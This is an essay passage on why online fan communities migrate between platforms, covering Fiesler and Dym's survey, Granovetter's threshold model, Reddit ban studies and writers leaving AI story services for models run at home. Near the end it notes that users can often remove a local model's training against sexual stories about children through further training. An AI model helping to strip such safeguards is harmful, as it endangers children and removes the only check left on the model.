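Fiesler and Dym conclude that a migration needs both a strong reason to leave and a workable alternative. Users were angry at FanFiction.Net in 2002 and LiveJournal in 2007, but large numbers left only once a suitable site existed. Wattpad's users could leave within days because AO3 already existed.

An alternative site is more attractive if people can bring their work with them. Dreamwidth, a blogging site that opened in 2009 on LiveJournal's software, could import a user's journal and find their friends if they used the same names. About 60% of the respondents who joined it imported their LiveJournal content. AO3 built tools for importing stories and whole archives. A fan-fiction writer's work is mostly plain text, so it is much easier to move than a game character or a companion's personality.

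Friends are harder to move. One interviewee described a stalemate in which people refused to leave until everyone they knew had left. A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how much can depend on a few individuals. For example, a forum might have 100 members. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave once one person has left, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. The first departure sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and the forum empties.

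Now suppose the second member is slightly more cautious and waits for two departures. The first person leaves and the other 99 stay. Members of the two forums are almost equally angry, but an observer would see a mass exodus from one and a minor dispute in the other. If a good new site then opens and everyone becomes willing to move after one fewer departure than before, the second forum empties too. This may be roughly what happened to LiveJournal between 2007 and 2011. If the model is right, a company can't infer how unpopular a rule is from how many people leave straight away.

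Moving has costs even when it succeeds. Fiesler and Dym asked respondents which problems they had met in all their moves.

| Problem | Respondents | Share of 1,886 |
|---|---|---|
| People lost track of each other | 1,518 | 80% |
| The community lost members | 1,207 | 64% |
| Stories or other content disappeared | 1,141 | 60% |
| Norms or values changed | 1,092 | 58% |
| Difficulty fitting into a new community | 1,066 | 57% |
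| Difficulty learning a new site | 814 | 43% |

More people reported losing touch with other fans than losing stories. One said that moving to Tumblr had killed the fandoms she belonged to, because she knew nobody there and couldn't work out how to use it. Dym and Fiesler, in *Generations, migrations, and the future of fandom's private spaces*, add that each move changes what fans expect about privacy. Older fans, who were used to closed groups, ended up on sites where anyone could read their conversations.

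Some fans move only gradually or temporarily. *Online moving of Chinese boys' love fans*, a study of readers and writers of romances between men, found that fans deal with censorship by combining several sites. They use commercial platforms for some things, fan-run sites for others, and off-platform links to reach the rest.

### What keeps people on a site

Respondents' most common reason for joining almost any site in the survey, given by more than 90%, was that it had content they liked. AO3 and Dreamwidth were unusual in that most people also joined for the site's values (65% and 63%, respectively). Of more than 1,500 respondents who had used AO3, only three had stopped.

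AO3 went offline on 29 October 2026 after a security incident. It was expected to be down for two to four weeks and returned on 15 November. The outage gave users a reason to go elsewhere, but the rule they cared about was intact and no other archive had the same 18 million works. In *Wake Up Call*, Cole (2026) summed up what they were doing in the meantime as "anything but Wattpad". When AO3 came back, so many people logged in at once that it seemed to be crashing again.

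The outage also showed a drawback of portable stories. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) describes how readers pooled their downloaded copies in shared folders, while others used AI coding tools to build replacement archives. The writers had not agreed to this and sent thousands of takedown requests. Some said they would delete their work from AO3 when it returned. Minkel traces the conflict to fandom's move away from LiveJournal, which left stories on one site and conversations on others, so many readers know a story well without knowing its author at all.

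### Does a ban reduce the behaviour or move it?

The best evidence on this question comes from hostile communities on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate forums. In 2015 Reddit banned two of these communities, one devoted to mocking fat people and one to racism against Black people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million posts and comments. They compiled a vocabulary of hate speech typical of the two forums, then compared the members' later behaviour with that of similar users unaffected by the ban.

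After the ban, more members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and hate speech did not increase significantly in the Reddit forums they moved to. The ban worked for Reddit, but the study doesn't cover what the members who left wrote afterwards on other sites, and its hate-speech vocabulary would have missed respelled slurs.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities, r/The_Donald (for supporters of Donald Trump) and r/Incels (for men who resent their lack of sexual partners), to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than before. But members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on the new site, while members of r/Incels showed no such clear increase.

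The second study qualifies the first. A ban reduces a community's reach, but it can leave the remaining members in a more extreme, unmoderated forum. However, the researchers chose two communities that managed to rebuild. Many banned forums presumably dissolved, so the average ban may work better than these two did.

Neither result applies easily to fiction. The Reddit communities shrank partly because they lost the passing traffic that brought in new members. The stories that LiveJournal and FanFiction.Net deleted were popular with ordinary readers, and the archive that accepted them now holds about 18 million works. A purge seems more likely to reduce material that few people want. That would favour narrow rules, such as AI Dungeon's single ban on the sexual exploitation of children, over broad ones against erotica.

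### Leaving an AI service

A person who writes private stories with a model has no audience or friends on the site, so they don't face the stalemate that kept people on LiveJournal, where users waited for each other to leave. In Granovetter's model, nearly all of these writers would leave regardless of what others did. This helps explain why NovelAI could attract thousands of AI Dungeon's players within days.

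On AI services, ties other than friendship make it hard to leave. A writer can paste a story into another service, but a companion's manner comes partly from the model, as Replika's users discovered, and export files don't include the model. Character.AI falls in between. Conversations there are private, but other users wrote most of the characters, and someone who leaves loses access to them.

These departures are also hard to see, because a person who stops writing with a chatbot may tell nobody. Fandom's migrations, by contrast, produced manifestos, new forums and, years later, survey respondents who could name the day they left.

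Unlike LiveJournal's writers, AI users can also replace the service with a program on their own computer. Many companies release models that anyone may download, though larger models need more powerful hardware. A model with 6 billion parameters, like the one NovelAI started with, takes up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 3 when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and an ordinary gaming computer can run it. The 70-billion-parameter model that NovelAI adapted in 2024 needs about 35 gigabytes even when compressed, more than most home graphics cards can hold. So a writer who switches to a home computer usually gives up some quality.

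A writer who runs a model at home gets rules that don't change overnight. No company stores the stories, reads them, sells them in a bankruptcy or loses them in a leak. This may be the best arrangement available for a survivor writing about abuse, or for someone whose war novel keeps tripping a filter. But the only safeguard against sexual stories about children is whatever the model learned in training, and users can often remove that with further training. Nobody will notice if a 14-year-old talks to the model about suicide or if a user makes repeated threats.

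A strict filter on a commercial service may push out both the writers it blocks by mistake and the people it was meant to stop. Once both groups have left, the service will record fewer violations and complaints. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could count what remained on Reddit, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could follow two communities to public websites, but researchers have no comparable way to count stories that people write at home.
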